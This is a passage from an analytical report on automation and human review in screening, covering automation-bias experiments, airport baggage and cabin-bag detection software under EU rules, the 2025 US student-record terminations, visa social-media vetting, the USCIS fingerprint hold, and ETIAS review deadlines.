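People also differ in how readily they accept a machine's advice. In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing,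 and randomized whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

| | Horowitz and Kahn | Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9,000 adults in nine countries | 236 cadets, compared with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university |
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 for the cadets |
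| Main measure | How often people changed their answer after advice | How often people followed wrong AI advice or rejected correct AI advice |
| Main result | People who knew a little about AI changed their answers most | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to be the most easily swayed by its advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

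Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so we cannot tell from these rates alone who trusted the AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn also found that among people who had done poorly in practice, greater familiarity with AI went with better use of its advice, and these people's accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

In the cadet study's easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group from the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public did so almost equally often for both.

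West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task, so they needed advice less. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The difference persisted when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, when many more people began using AI tools.

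The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that the cadets' education had not reduced algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right, and keeping a right answer is not rejecting advice. Each person had five easy rounds, and AI advice came in about four rounds out of nine, so there were roughly 1,560 easy rounds with advice for the public and 520 for the cadets. The analysis covers about as many, 1,592 and 516.

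Neither survey closely resembles a checkpoint. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody worked through months of false alarms. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, even when it came from the "extensively tested" AI, and ten rounds without feedback gave people little chance to discover this. The surveys also couldn't measure what people overlook when a machine raises no alarm. They are best read as evidence of how people treat an unfamiliar adviser at first. The link between skill and independence probably carries over to checkpoints, since Hügli and colleagues' screeners also gained least from alarms when they were good at the task and confident.

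### Too much trust and too little

How far officers trust an alarm depends mostly on how often past alarms were right and on whether they can check this one by eye. How far they should trust it depends on something else, the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that a flagged bag contains a bomb, S the cost of searching it and M the cost of missing a bomb. If a search always finds the bomb, the officer should order one whenever

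p × M > S, or p > S/M.

Suppose that one bag in ten million contains a bomb, and that a machine detects 90% of bombs but also flags 6% of other bags. About one alarm in 670,000 is then correct. If a search costs $5, searching a flagged bag is worthwhile as long as a missed bomb would cost more than about $3.3 million, and losing an airliner would cost far more. An officer who dismisses such an alarm is therefore trusting the machine too little, even though the bag almost certainly contains no bomb.

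Officers don't learn this rule from experience, because almost all the alarms they see are false. Urging them to take alarms more seriously is therefore unlikely to work for long. Requiring a search after every alarm would work better, though it would mean more searches. It would also spare officers from having to justify each search to an impatient queue.

Too much trust is harder to correct by rule. When the machine in this example raises no alarm, the chance of a bomb is about one in 94 million, so an officer who only glances at the image will be right almost every time. The value of a longer look depends on whether the officer can see what the machine missed. The screeners in the misplaced-alarm experiment found most of the bombs that the detector had left unmarked, so letting them relax would have meant missing more bombs. On the harder images of 2022, screeners found few of the unmarked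 bombs, and a rule that made them look longer might only have lengthened the queue.

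## What is gained and lost when a machine clears bags that no officer sees?

At many airports, explosives detectors clear most checked suitcases without an officer seeing an image of them. The airport needs fewer officers and moves bags faster, but it misses anything they would have found in the bags the machine cleared. Software can now clear cabin bags the same way, but more could be missed because officers also have to find guns and knives in those bags.

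### Three levels of inspection

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) describes screening at US airports with detectors built into their baggage conveyors. At the first level, a CT scanner searches each bag for signatures of explosives. If the scanner raises an alarm, an officer at the second level examines an image of the suspicious item, often in a central room that receives images from several machines. The officer can clear the bag if the item is plainly harmless. Otherwise the belt diverts the bag to a third level, where an officer opens it, searches it and swabs it for traces of explosive.

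A TSA official estimated that having officers review the images of bags that raise an alarm would reduce the number of bags they need to open by 40% to 60%. If 200 of every 1,000 bags raised an alarm, officers would look at 200 images and open 80 to 120 bags. The machine would clear the other 800 bags without an officer seeing them.

Checked baggage suits automated clearance because the machine needs to detect only one kind of threat. Passengers can't reach a suitcase in the hold during the flight, so a gun or knife inside it poses no danger to the aircraft.

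### What the conveyor belts saved

When Congress ordered explosives screening of every checked bag after September 2001, the TSA had too little time to rebuild baggage halls. So it put minivan-sized scanners in airport lobbies, where officers lifted each bag on and off. Most smaller airports relied on trace detectors, which required an officer to swab every bag. The TSA's 2003 estimates put both methods as slower than screening in rebuilt baggage halls.

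| Equipment | Bags per hour per machine |
|---|---|
| Trace detector, with an officer swabbing each bag | 36 |
| CT scanner in a lobby | 120–180 |
| CT scanner built into the conveyor | 250–425 |

Staffing differed even more. A typical lobby unit, with one scanner and three trace detectors, needed 19 officers to screen 376 bags an hour, or about 20 bags per officer. A scanner on the conveyor needed 4.25 officers to screen 425 bags an hour, or 100 per officer.

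In May 2004 the TSA estimated that conveyor systems at nine airports would cut the number of officers and supervisors by 78%, from 6,645 to 1,477. The government would save $1.3 billion over seven years and recover its initial investment in just over a year, though it would lose about $90 million at one of the airports. The savings depended heavily on how much of the terminal needed rebuilding. The building work at the nine airports was expected to cost about $1.3 billion, not counting the scanners.

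These official figures are mostly forecasts, because only Boston had finished its system by then. They also don't measure the effect of letting a machine clear bags unseen, since the lobby scanners already did that. The savings came from faster scanning and from using belts instead of staff to lift bags. A passenger checkpoint already has a belt, so alarm-only viewing there is unlikely to cut staff by 78%.

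The figures for trace detectors, which rely on officers to swab bags, come closer to comparing people with machines. Even a lobby scanner handled more than three times as many bags as a trace detector, and GAO noted that officers may miss explosives if they swab incorrectly.

Faster screening can also improve security by shortening queues. Screening machines in airport lobbies created crowds, and TSA officials worried that the crowds could become targets. In December 1985, gunmen killed 13 people at Rome's airport and three at Vienna's. Lifting suitcases injured officers, and security directors called this a significant concern at 110 airports that used trace detectors.

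Even so, officials at 28 of the 45 airports that were planning or building conveyor systems told GAO that they could not or would not proceed without TSA funding.

### From the hold to the cabin

Cabin bags must be screened for guns and knives as well as explosives. CT scanners detect explosives better than older X-ray machines that show a bag from a few fixed angles, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre. But CASRA explains that these detectors recognise explosives by their material, whereas software has to recognise guns and knives by their shape. Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) do this. Using APIDS with explosives detection makes alarm-only viewing possible, in which officers see only the bags that trigger an alarm.

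European law allows software to clear some bags without an officer viewing the image. An officer must view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine, but if the scanner is an explosives detection system, APIDS software may analyse the image instead. An earlier version of the rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), had a chapter on "auto clear software". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) replaced that chapter with one on APIDS.

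The regulation requires staff to screen a bag again by another method after an explosives alarm, so an officer can't dismiss the alarm just by looking at the picture. Scanners installed before July 2023 and used without APIDS are exempt, unless the officer can't identify the item. When APIDS raises an alarm for something like a knife, the officer only has to be satisfied that the bag contains nothing prohibited.

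### Approval before use

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates laboratory tests of screening equipment. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* lists France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as contributing authorities. A product that passes is automatically eligible for EU approval, but national authorities decide whether to approve it for their airports. Suppliers advertise "ECAC certification", although ECAC says its evaluation is not a certification.

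On 7 January 2026, ECAC (2026) listed one APIDS product, SeeTrue's software for the Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT scanners. On 10 April, it added Smiths Detection's software for its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner. Both products met Standard 1, one of three APIDS standards. In late July, ECAC still listed only these two suppliers.

The public regulation does not set out how the three standards differ. SeeTrue (2026) says Standard 1 is enough for alarm-only viewing if the scanner also meets C3, an explosives detection standard. Under C3, passengers can leave laptops and liquids in their bags, according to a presentation by Amsterdam's Schiphol airport (2018). SeeTrue's interpretation fits the regulation, which allows APIDS to replace the officer's review of each image without requiring a particular one of the three standards. Smiths Detection likewise announced that its April result "clears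 the way" for alarm-only screening.

Some countries had approved the software earlier. The Dutch security authority approved the Smiths product in October 2024 and SeeTrue's in April 2025, after tests by the research organisation TNO, according to Smiths Detection (2024) and SeeTrue (2025). Dharma (2025) reports in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints* that the German Federal Police's technology centre certified the Smiths software against Standard 1 and extra national requirements. Smiths Detection called the German decision a "step toward the ambition of alarm only viewing", which suggests German airports had not yet reached that stage.

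Frankfurt's airport has installed APIDS software on more than 50 CT scanners, covering every terminal. Bielby (2026) reported the deployment on 28 January in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*. Fraport, the airport's operator, says in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that the software helps staff evaluate X-ray images and that staff make the final decisions. Fraport does not mention letting bags through without an officer seeing them.

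The first US installations also appear to assist officers. SeeTrue's software shows its results on the scanner operator's screen, according to HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification*. AAP reported that the company installed it first in PreCheck lanes at Indianapolis and then at airports serving World Cup host cities.

### Taking decisions away from officers

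An experiment with professional screeners suggests that a machine's alarm is sometimes more useful when an officer can't overrule it. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of finding explosives. Screeners worked without automation, resolved the machine's alarms on screen, or worked with a machine whose alarms automatically sent bags to a further search. Screeners and machine together detected explosives best when the alarms sent bags to a further search automatically. They also stopped slightly more harmless bags, an increase the researchers considered acceptable for an airport.

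Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the machine, with both improvised bombs and bare explosives. Experienced screeners were already good at finding improvised bombs, which often have recognisable parts such as wires and a detonator. The machine improved only their detection of bare explosives. However, the screeners came from two airports and differed in how familiar they were with automation, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

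This experiment does not show that alarm-only viewing is safe, because it tested automatic decisions that prevented officers from dismissing alarms. Under alarm-only viewing, officers never see the bags that raise no alarm. Suppose a machine detects 90% of bombs and wrongly flags 6% of harmless bags, while an officer working alone detects 80% and wrongly stops 4%. If their errors are independent and a search always finds a bomb, the possible arrangements give these results.

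| Arrangement | Bombs stopped | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% | 4% |
| Officer checks every image, and staff search every bag that either flags | 98% | 9.8% |
| Staff search every bag the machine flags, and no officer checks the rest | 90% | 6% |
| Officer sees only alarms and may dismiss them | 72% | 0.24% |

If officers stop looking at images without alarms, the share of bombs missed rises from 2% to 10%. In return, they no longer view 94% of the images, and staff search about 40% fewer harmless bags. Letting officers dismiss alarms on screen almost eliminates unnecessary searches, but then a bomb is stopped only if both the machine and the officer recognise it. When an airport uses APIDS, EU rules prevent officers from dismissing alarms on screen for explosives but allow it for guns and knives.

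The officer looks more useful if we assume that their errors are independent of the machine's. If the bombs that the machine misses are also hard for people to see, as with the harder images in the 2022 experiment, an officer might find only 30% of them. Checking every image would then raise detection from 90% to 93%.

*Effects of False Alarms and Miscues of Explosive Detection Systems* (Hügli and Schwaninger, 2025) recommends explicitly instructing officers to search the whole image after an explosives alarm, because misplaced alarms can distract them.

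### Passengers per hour

Two new lanes at Munich screened an average of 260 passengers an hour, compared with 100 in the old ones, according to Lufthansa Group's *Schlange stehen muss nicht sein* (2020). Lufthansa Group helped with the trial and was arguing for more such lanes. The new lanes had other new equipment besides CT scanners, and passengers could leave laptops and liquids in their bags, so the comparison cannot show how much time alarm-only viewing would save.

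The claims for APIDS itself come only from suppliers. SeeTrue promised "higher throughput with less headcount" in Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software*. Smiths Detection promised a "transformational uplift in efficiency", but neither company gave a figure that an airport could test.

The gain depends on whether viewing images is the slowest step in the lane. US passengers carry an average of about 2.3 cabin bags. At ten seconds per image, one officer can view 360 images an hour, enough for about 155 passengers. The lane that Kierzkowski and colleagues observed handled 124 passengers an hour. If they carried a similar number of bags, having officers view only the images that trigger an alarm would save officers' time but wouldn't shorten the queue much.

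A lane handling 260 passengers an hour would produce about 600 images, too many for one officer. If one image in six raised an alarm and each alarm took 20 seconds to judge, one officer could judge the alarms from almost two such lanes. Airports could pool this work by sending the images to a central room, as they do for checked bags, but they would still need staff in the lanes to search bags.

### Blind spots

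Travellers and independent researchers can't check how well the approved software performs. The Commission sets out the detailed requirements in an unpublished decision. ECAC shares test reports with its member states but publishes only a list of the products that pass. Regulators have good reason to hide which threats a machine tends to miss, because attackers could use that information. They have less reason to hide false alarm rates, which affect how long passengers wait and which an attacker could estimate by watching a lane.

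Secrecy also does not rule out an independent audit. For its 2005 report, GAO reviewed the TSA's covert tests of checked baggage screening and kept sensitive findings out of the public version. European auditors could examine APIDS in the same way.

Software may also fail to recognise a weapon unlike those in its training data. An officer might stop a bag because something looks odd, whereas Passenger Terminal Today describes the Smiths software as flagging "defined prohibited items". This problem is probably smaller for explosives, because EU rules require explosives detectors to work regardless of the material's shape or position and to raise an alarm if another item prevents detection. The published rules for APIDS contain neither requirement.

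Engineers can update the software when a new threat appears, and Schiphol cited this as one reason for buying CT scanners. But ECAC's evaluation applies only to the configuration it lists, including the software version and tray model, so an update may need further assessment before airports can use it. An agency can warn its officers about a new weapon the same day, but the warning is of little use if they don't see the images.

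A fault in the software can affect every lane that uses it. Officers make different mistakes, so an attacker can't count on the next officer missing a knife that the last one missed. With software, a 90% detection rate could mean that every knife has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, or that one design in ten always gets through. An attacker who found such a design could use it repeatedly. A single update could repair the fault everywhere, but only after someone had discovered it. Using different suppliers' software in different lanes would reduce the danger.

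Officers may also lose skills they rarely use. ICAO warns that people have to take over when an automated system fails, and recommends maintaining the skills needed to do so. An officer who had seen only alarms for a year might suddenly have to search ordinary images while a queue built up. However, seeing only alarms could make it easier to stay attentive, because officers would view fewer images and a larger share of them would contain threats.

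Random image review, in which officers check a small share of the images that raised no alarm, would keep officers in practice and prevent attackers from being sure that nobody would look. But it would be a poor way to measure what the software misses. US officers find about 6,700 guns a year. If software missed a tenth of them and officers reviewed 1% of the images it cleared, only about seven of the missed guns would appear in the sample each year, and the officers might overlook some of those.

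Test images with fictitious threats can also keep officers alert. If officers view only the bags that raise an alarm, the system would also have to add a false alarm, or they would never see the test. These images do not test the detection software if the system inserts them after the software has analysed the scan. To find out what the software misses, staff have to put real test objects through the scanner.

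### Screening during the flight

Agencies can also avoid some delays by examining bags while passengers are in the air. *Airline security in the cloud* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a system, co-developed by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that analyses scans of checked bags on flights to the United States. It is meant to spare arriving passengers a queue during their layover. CAPA, an aviation news service, has covered a remote baggage screening programme involving Seoul's Incheon airport, Atlanta's airport and US customs.

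Officers can review scans thoroughly during the flight without making anyone wait. If an aircraft carried 300 checked bags, one officer taking ten seconds per image could view every scan in 50 minutes, much less than the length of a long flight. In-flight analysis is useful for customs checks or before a connecting flight, but it can't protect the flight already in progress, so screening at the departure airport still has to find any bomb before the bag goes on board.

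## What happened when US visa vetting was first rushed and then expanded?

In spring 2025, thousands of foreign students in the United States lost their recorded immigration status because their names matched entries in a police database, often for minor or dismissed charges. Officials had spent only minutes on each match, and within weeks they were restoring the records. The government then added new checks without first creating the capacity to handle them. Officers began reading visa applicants' social media, which delayed some interviews in India by months. In April 2026, the immigration agency held up approvals while computers checked applicants' fingerprints a second time.

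### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

A visa lets a foreign student enter the United States. To stay, the student needs valid status, which depends on following rules such as studying full time. Universities and government agencies track status in a database called SEVIS. In mid-March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began comparing student records with the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. NCIC lists missing people and people who were arrested but never charged, as well as people with convictions.

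Andre Watson, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that runs SEVIS, explained the operation to Judge Ana Reyes on 29 April. The figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

| Stage | Students |
|---|---|
| Names compared with NCIC | just under 1.3 million |
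| First matches | over 16,000 |
| Left after a first reduction | 13,900 |
| Sent to the State Department | just over 6,400 |
| Valid visas that the State Department revoked | over 3,000 |

Computers compared the names in batches. Ten to 20 federal employees worked on the project for two to three weeks, with help from contractors. At 40 hours a week, the employees had between 800 and 2,400 hours. If they had spent all of that time on the 16,000 matches, they would have had three to nine minutes for each one. In that time they had to confirm that the student was the person listed in NCIC, and then sort the case by charge and outcome.

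The later steps went faster. Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April, and officials there replied by email at 3:35 p.m. the next day. They asked DHS to end the SEVIS records of students who had no valid visa, and asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of the others. Fifteen minutes later, or just over a second per student, a DHS official ordered staff to end the records of everyone on the list. The State Department's email had not requested this for students with valid visas.

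Watson maintained that his staff had reviewed the matches "case-by-case". AIP considers it unclear whether this review spared anyone.

### The right person, the wrong conclusion

When the government reviewed the final matches, it found that 23 of them, or about 0.4%, had linked a student to someone else's NCIC record. The more common error was to conclude too much from a correct match, which showed only that the student had an entry in a police database.

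Akshar Patel, who was weeks away from a degree in information systems, had once been cited for reckless driving. The case was dismissed, and he had disclosed it to government agencies at least twice. *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the case of Mansi Bushireddy, whom police arrested for shoplifting in 2023. The case against her ended after she completed an awareness course and community service. Her NCIC entry included the word "DISMISSED", but ICE still ended her SEVIS record on 4 April 2025, and she found out from her university.

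Under the regulation on criminal activity, a student fails to maintain status if convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Bushireddy's case met none of these conditions. People handled every list, but they relied too much on automation.

More automation might have helped. Bushireddy's entry gave the charge and its outcome, so a simple program could have set aside her case and every other case with a recorded dismissal. Staff could then have spent their few minutes per match on serious charges and on entries with no outcome.

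A software menu may have made the damage worse. To end a record, staff had to choose a reason from a list, and for Patel they chose "failure to maintain status". DHS's website told students whose records ended for a violation of status to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. Johnny Walker, the government's lawyer, conceded that this was not necessarily the right option. He guessed that staff had picked it because only that option had a text box for entering the NCIC match, but stressed that he had no first-hand information.

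The government argued that ending a student's record was only a "red flag" for universities and agencies to follow up, and that the students were still in the country lawfully. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chen v. Noem*, a federal court in California rejected this argument because DHS's own materials treated the end of a record as the end of status.

Reyes suggested writing to the universities as a simpler way to raise a red flag. A letter that gave each student two weeks to reply would have delayed the operation by two weeks. Patel could have replied that the government already knew about his citation.

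### Restoring the records

A government witness estimated that officials had ended about 5,500 SEVIS records between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. By the hearing on 29 April, students had filed about 60 lawsuits, some on behalf of large groups. If each lawsuit took officials and government lawyers only 40 hours, the total would be 2,400 hours, equal to the highest estimate of the time federal employees spent on the matches.

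ICE began restoring records on 25 April. A government lawyer explained in an email that the agency was still "developing a policy" on when to end them (Garcia, Kim and Zaru, 2025, *Trump administration restores status of international students after abrupt terminations*). ICE issued the policy the next day. AIP reports that on 22 May the California court barred the government nationwide from undoing the restorations.

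ICE eventually restored every record it had ended under the programme, but SEVIS can't delete events, so each record still shows that ICE once ended it. The State Department did not reinstate the visas it had revoked. A student with a restored record but a revoked visa may stay and study, but one who goes home to visit a sick parent needs a new visa to return, and US courts generally can't review a refusal.

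The litigation has lasted far longer than the programme. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that ICE had acted arbitrarily in Bushireddy's case. A South Dakota court reached the same conclusion in the case of a postdoctoral researcher with a dismissed drink-driving charge and a traffic violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). A Boston judge has allowed a higher education group to challenge the visa revocations, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) reports.

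The State Department has meanwhile continued to revoke student visas and reported revoking 8,000 in 2025, most of them after the students had encounters with the police. AIP could not establish whether officials still act on simple NCIC matches.

### Reading applicants' posts

On 27 May 2025 the State Department paused new interviews for student visas while it prepared to examine applicants' online presence. The pause lasted several weeks, and officers then began reviewing students' social media profiles. From 15 December the department extended the review to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and their families. Bloomberg Law's *H-1B Visa Interviews Delayed in India Amid Social Media Review* (2025) reports that these applicants had to make their profiles public. In a cable, the department told officers to look for work involving "censorship" of free speech and encouraged them to read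 résumés and LinkedIn pages.

The department announced the December change at most two weeks before it took effect. Consulates in India then began emailing people with interviews from 15 December onwards, postponing many of the interviews to March 2026 or later, some to the summer. The consulate in Chennai cited "operational constraints" and the need to ensure that no visa recipient was a threat. It said it "must reduce the number of applicants each day", but the email text Bloomberg Law published included no daily figure. The State Department did not answer Bloomberg Law's question about how many appointments would move. The emails and lawyers' accounts are good evidence that people lost their interviews, but they don't show how far capacity fell.

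A little extra reading per applicant can delay some people by months if the calendar is already full. Suppose an officer interviews 60 people a day for five minutes each, and must now also spend five minutes reading each person's profiles. In the same working hours, the officer can see only 30 people. The other 30 lose their appointments, and they must wait until March if the consulate has no earlier slots. Those who keep their appointments wait no longer than before. If demand stays above 30 a day, the queue keeps growing, as the queue formula predicts.

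The staff time might be modest. At five minutes each, reviewing 100,000 applicants would take about 8,300 hours, a year's work for roughly four officers. At half an hour each, it would take 25 officers a year. But hiring and training even 25 consular officers takes longer than the two weeks' notice that applicants had.

The timing made things worse, because December is one of the busiest seasons for visa applications in India. Many H-1B workers go home for the holidays and renew their visas there. They could not try a consulate in a third country, because in September the department had restricted them to applying in their country of nationality or residence. James Hollis, an immigration lawyer, called the rescheduling an intentional decision to disrupt travel. The delays alone don't prove intent, since poor planning could also have caused them. But the department could have predicted the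 shortage, because consulates know how many interviews they have booked.

### Waiting for a computer

In 2026, applicants for green cards, asylum and citizenship waited for a new check that required staff to read very little. In February, an executive order directed federal criminal justice agencies to share more of their records with DHS. From 27 April, the FBI's fingerprint system returned fuller criminal histories to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides these applications. USCIS told its officers not to approve any pending case without the new check, according to Reuters' *US mandates what it calls enhanced security checks for immigration applicants*.

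Applicants usually did not have to do anything. *USCIS Delays Adjudications for Re-Submission of Fingerprint-Based Background Checks* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen, explains that officers resubmitted the fingerprints already on file. Interviews were still expected to go ahead, but most approvals had to wait for the results. Brown (2026) notes in *USCIS Enhanced Security Vetting* that officers did not need to repeat the check for cases they intended to refuse. The hold therefore affected people whom officers might otherwise have approved.

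Pelta and Usluca (2026), in *USCIS Expected to Pause Adjudication of All Fingerprint-Based Benefit Requests*, expected new applicants to face a further delay because USCIS would not process their fingerprints until it had rechecked all the older cases. The only exception Pelta and Usluca knew of was for people who already had a date for their citizenship ceremony. Immigration lawyers unofficially estimated that millions of cases were affected.

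USCIS said any delay "should be brief". In late May, Brown wrote that the agency was rerunning fingerprints in large batches and expected to finish most cases by the end of the month. But Brown also warned applicants to prepare to wait weeks or months longer. In early June, members of Congress were still asking USCIS and the FBI how long the rechecks would take and whether anyone had analysed the FBI's capacity to do them.

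Figures on citizenship applications don't show when the hold eased. INDIA New England News' *US Citizenship Approvals Slow as Application Backlog Tops 813,000* (2026) appeared in October, almost six months after the hold began. Mendoza's *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Speed Up Citizenship Process* (2026) reports that approvals fell by 72% in the first eight months of 2026. If that figure is a comparison with the same months of 2025, the fingerprint check can't explain the whole drop. The hold began on 27 April, so even if it had blocked every approval until the end of August, it would have cut the eight-month total by only about 52%.

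Part of the remainder probably came from a separate hold. Since January, USCIS had been delaying applications from people who were born in or were citizens of countries under a US travel ban. A federal court ended that policy in June, according to Stony Brook University's *Court Orders Changes to USCIS Application Processing* (2026). The ruling did not end the fingerprint hold, which applied to people of any nationality.

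### Was the earlier vetting inadequate?

The government's best argument is that officials can't act on records they have never seen. Brown says the wider FBI access may turn up records from places that did not previously share them with immigration authorities. People also change after they arrive. Watson told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that in more than four years in his post he knew of no earlier check of students on this scale, so an arrest for a serious crime might have escaped notice for a long time. Monthly record searches look for such changes among Americans with security clearances.

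This supports looking at the records, but it doesn't justify acting on them within a day or show that the new checks find much. To judge the fingerprint recheck, we would need to know how many applicants had a serious record that the old check missed. The wider access also brings in juvenile records, sealed records and arrests that never led to a conviction, which may be weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

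According to *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019), senators had already called for social media checks after the San Bernardino attack, because of reports that the attackers' accounts had contained signs of extremism. But officers who review public profiles can catch such signs only if the applicant posted them publicly under an account the officers can find.

In 2017 the DHS inspector general examined four pilot programmes that used social media to screen immigrants. Each had at least one basic weakness, such as failing to find damaging information or to link an account confidently to the right applicant. These trials are almost a decade old, and making applicants open their profiles to the public may make it easier to match accounts to people. But this requirement can't reveal an account that an applicant has hidden, so dishonest applicants who are careful are the least likely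 to face questions.

Critics also object to what officers are looking for. An officer can learn about an applicant's work and perhaps their opinions from a past job in "censorship", but little about whether they would commit violence. Applicants who know that an officer will read their posts, including many who pose no threat, may delete them or stop writing about politics. Reuters reports that human rights groups argue the wider immigration crackdown has violated free speech and due process. DHS launched the student programme to carry out an executive order on antisemitism, but searching for shoplifting charges and traffic stops is a very poor way to find antisemites.

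Reyes also criticised the student programme's cost, asking why a government that was cutting research spending had used up to 20 employees to look for students with speeding records. Those employees' wages were probably a small part of the total cost, because students also paid lawyers, universities had to find out what the entries meant, and judges across the country heard much the same case.

### Analysts, software and a new vetting centre

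In December 2025 USCIS announced a vetting centre and said it planned to use AI there. The centre is separate from the National Vetting Center, which President Trump established in 2018 to bring immigration and intelligence agencies together.

The government had tried to automate this kind of work before. ICE wanted software that would monitor immigrants continuously and use machine learning to give each visa applicant a red or green light, partly by predicting whether the person would contribute to society. Sharma reports that 52 technologists warned in a letter that an algorithm could not make such judgements accurately or ethically. ICE dropped the request in May 2018, saying that no ready-made product was good enough. It instead gave General Dynamics a $113 million contract to provide 180 analysts. That is about $630,000 per analyst over the life of the contract, including training and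 management.

Language models have since made it much easier to translate and summarise thousands of posts, so ICE's reason for giving up is weaker now. The technologists' objection still applies, because no agency has a reliable record of which past applicants went on to "contribute to society". Without that record, nobody can train a program to predict who will, or measure how often the program is wrong.

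The new centre's effect on delay will therefore depend on what USCIS uses the AI for. Software could save officers much of their reading by gathering an applicant's public posts, but using it to flag suspicious opinions could give them more to read, because someone has to resolve every flag. According to Brown, USCIS has also described plans for automatic notices when new criminal information appears about a person. The agency would then not have to recheck everyone at once, but it would need staff to follow up the notices, as DCSA found with its alerts on cleared employees.

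### How much of the delay was human?

The initial delay in April 2026 came from the decision to recheck every pending case and stop approvals in the meantime. Officers' judgement added almost nothing to the wait, since officers only had to resubmit fingerprints for a computer to compare.

A different order of work might have avoided most of the delay. Suppose that 3 million cases needed a recheck, that the FBI's system could process 100,000 a day, and that 300,000 of the cases were otherwise ready for approval. The people ready for approval would wait 15 days on average if USCIS sent the cases in random order, but a day and a half if it sent theirs first. The other applicants would lose little, because the system would still finish all the checks in 30 days and their cases weren't ready for a decision.

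In India, human review did reduce the number of interviews, so it is more to blame there. But it explains the extra minutes per case better than the months of delay. The State Department could have kept the December appointments and applied the new review only to later bookings, or added officers before starting. Keeping those appointments would have meant issuing some visas without the extra check for a few more months, a risk the department had accepted for H-1B workers until then.

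In the student programme, by contrast, officials moved too fast. A few more minutes per case would have been enough for them to notice the word "DISMISSED", and sending a letter would have exposed many of the errors that a reader missed.

Human review can add to the wait after an automated check has finished. Brown expects the fuller FBI records to lead officers to ask more applicants for evidence about old arrests. Someone like Bushireddy, with one dismissed charge, could wait for the computer to find the arrest and then for an officer to read the court papers confirming the dismissal.

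## Does a duty of human review work, and what does it cost in time?

As a compromise, many governments let a machine sort the cases but require a person to confirm any result that could count against someone. People with clean records get a quick answer, and the delay is usually modest because reviewers see only a small share of cases. The protection varies much more, since a reviewer may catch most of the machine's errors or simply approve them.

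### Minutes for most travellers, days for a few

The regulation for ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, makes this compromise law. The central system compares each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects the system to approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes, according to its *ETIAS/EES*.

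Staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which Frontex runs, check the matches and delete the false ones. They send the remaining files to a national unit, usually in the country whose data triggered the match. That unit can ask the applicant for documents and, as a last resort, for an interview. The European Union set a time limit for each step.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Central Unit checks the match | 12 hours |
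| Other countries or Europol give an opinion | 60 hours |
| National unit decides or asks for more information | 96 hours from the application |
| Applicant supplies the information | 10 days |
| National unit decides, if it wants no interview | 96 hours |
| National unit sends an invitation to an interview | 72 hours from receiving the information |
| Interview takes place | 10 days from the invitation |
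| National unit decides after the interview | 48 hours |

A request for more information can therefore extend the process to 18 days, and an interview can extend it to 29. The consumer group Which? gives maximums of 14 and 30 days in *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. Few applicants should wait that long. If 3% of applicants waited the full 96 hours and everyone else got an instant answer, the average wait would be just under three hours.

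The limits are tight for the reviewers, though. If the Central Unit and a consulted country both use all their time, the national unit has 24 hours left. If a consulted country or Europol misses its deadline, the law treats its silence as a favourable opinion. Canada's security screening has no such default, and its late files accumulate. The European rule prevents an overworked office in one country from holding up an applicant, but the unit that decides won't receive a warning that the office had no time to write.

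### Two hundred staff and no launch date

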